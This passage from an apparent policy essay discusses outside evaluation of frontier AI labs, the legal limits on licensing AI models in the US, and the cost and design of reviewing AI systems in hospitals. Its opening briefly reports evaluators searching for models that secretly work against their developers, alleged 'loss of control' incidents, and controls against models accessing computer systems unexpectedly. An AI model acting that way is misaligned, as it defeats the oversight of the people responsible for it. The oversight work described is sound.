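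Only the developer can see everything in its own laboratory, so recent changes have tried to give outsiders more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal models, code and monitoring systems. Apollo Research will look for models that could secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the agreements, over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

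Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can see much more than those who test a finished product, but they need the developer's permission to be there. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed in September, adds some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which is the right problem to address after the Hugging Face incident. But each company hires its own auditor, and nobody outside the company can order it to stop a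 dangerous test.

### Legal limits on approval

A compulsory permit would need a firmer legal basis than an executive order. Just Security, a website on law and national security, argued in June that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new law, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

Mark and Scher (2025) reach a similar conclusion about Congress in *Governing AI R&D*. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. A general power to protect consumers, for instance, would be a weak basis for deciding which frontier models the country may use.

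A permit could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, challenged rules that required a licence to publish it. A federal court agreed that his code was speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the form that instructs a machine, and the case never set a binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms, which researchers use to communicate ideas, but not its weights, which are instructions to a computer.

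If courts treated releasing a model as speech, a permit requirement would be a *prior restraint*, a government block on speech before it happens. Such restraints are sometimes lawful. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a state could require a censor's approval for films only if the censor decided quickly and a court could promptly review a refusal. Mark and Scher expect a well-designed approval system for models to survive, partly because it would include procedural safeguards. The secret framework would be a poor template for a compulsory system because it has no published deadline for a final decision and no published appeal process.

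Companies also have a right to fair procedure before the government takes away something they are legally entitled to. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define when a developer becomes entitled to an approval. A hospital whose permit was revoked could claim a similar right, so lawmakers would also have to specify whether an inspector could stop a dangerous system before holding a hearing.

Site permits would probably raise fewer free speech problems than model approvals, because an official who stops a hospital from automating its drug orders is regulating medical care rather than publication. But site permits would still need authority from Congress or a state. Agencies also work slowly while AI changes fast, which Mark and Scher consider the largest obstacle to approving models, and site permits would face the same obstacle.

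### The arithmetic of reviewing every hospital

Suppose a country has 6,000 hospitals, each with five AI systems, and suppliers update each system four times a year. All these figures are invented, though the United States has roughly that many hospitals. If each installation and each update needs its own review, the first year's work is:

*(6,000 × 5) + (6,000 × 5 × 4) = 30,000 + 120,000 = 150,000 reviews*

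Four fifths of the work comes from updates. It would recur every year, even if no hospital ever bought another system.

A regulator could reduce the load by publishing *standard envelopes*, the hospital equivalent of the standard scenarios for drones. The table is based on the assumptions that a review takes a week and that each reviewer completes 40 a year and costs $200,000 to employ.

| Share covered by standard envelopes | Individual reviews left | Reviewers needed | Yearly cost |
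|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150,000 | 3,750 | $750 million |
| 80% | 30,000 | 750 | $150 million |
| 95% | 7,500 | 188 | $38 million |

The full load would need far fewer people than the United States employs as bank examiners, so it is more realistic than it first looks. But it covers only hospitals, and even the cheapest version would cost almost four times what the federal testing centre receives for all its work. People who understand both AI and hospital wards would also be hard to find, whatever the salary.

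Delay might be a bigger problem than cost. If a model had four updates a year and each took six weeks to review, including time in the queue, hospitals would spend nearly half the year running a version that the supplier had already replaced and that might have known faults.

### Class approvals

A standard envelope is a *class approval*, because it covers a type of setting instead of a single site. In the first year, at 95% coverage, hospitals would make 142,500 declarations that no official had checked in advance.

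Relying on declarations weakens the check where it matters most, because a hospital that has removed its pharmacist has a strong incentive to declare that it still has one. Inspecting a random 2% of declarations would require 2,850 visits and about 71 more reviewers. Any one false declaration would still have only a small chance of being caught, so the penalty would need to be large to deter false ones.

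An honest declaration can also be wrong if the envelope leaves out something important. If the regulator didn't know that the model did badly with handwritten notes, the same gap could affect up to 28,500 installations. Individual reviewers would make mistakes too, but they wouldn't all make the same one. A regulator could start with narrow envelopes and widen them as evidence came in, though this would require more individual reviews in the early years.

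### Accredited reviewers

The government could also accredit private reviewers and let hospitals hire them. Private reviewers could recruit staff faster than a government department can, and their specialists could work across many hospitals, though the number of reviews wouldn't fall.

But reviewers who depend on hospitals for business may be too lenient, and Europe's experience with medical devices is a warning. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The auditors announced their visits, and the company hid the evidence beforehand. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and the EU later required unannounced audits.

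Regulators could assign reviewers to hospitals at random and pay the reviewers from a common fund, so that a hospital couldn't choose a lenient one. They could also repeat a sample of reviews themselves and withdraw accreditation from reviewers who were consistently too lenient. Each of these measures takes some of the government staff time that accreditation was supposed to save.

### When an update reopens an approval

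Most of the 120,000 update reviews would be duplicates, because hospitals buy the same products. If 50 products accounted for all 30,000 installations, suppliers would issue only 200 different updates a year. One central team could test each update, and a hospital would need a new review only if the update changed something its own approval depended on.

The rule would have to specify which changes reopen an approval. A new underlying model, a new tool, a new group of patients or the loss of a human check could each do so, but a corrected spelling on the screen would not. For changes in between, suppliers could agree the tests in advance, as makers of medical devices already can.

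Central testing would miss an update that worked well in most hospitals but badly in a few. The differences between sites in the sepsis studies suggest this could happen. Hospitals could reduce the risk by running the new version silently beside the old one for a week or two, but small hospitals might see too few cases to notice a difference.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the rule allowed any update that raised the error rate by no more than 5%. After twelve such updates over three years, the system could be making 80% more errors than the version the regulator approved, although no single update had triggered a review. The supplier should therefore have to compare each update with the version originally approved, rather than the one it replaces.

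Urgent security repairs need an exception, because waiting six weeks could leave a hospital open to attack. The hospital could install the repair immediately and have it tested afterwards. Suppliers would be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent, so the regulator would have to limit what an urgent update may change and check that suppliers complied.
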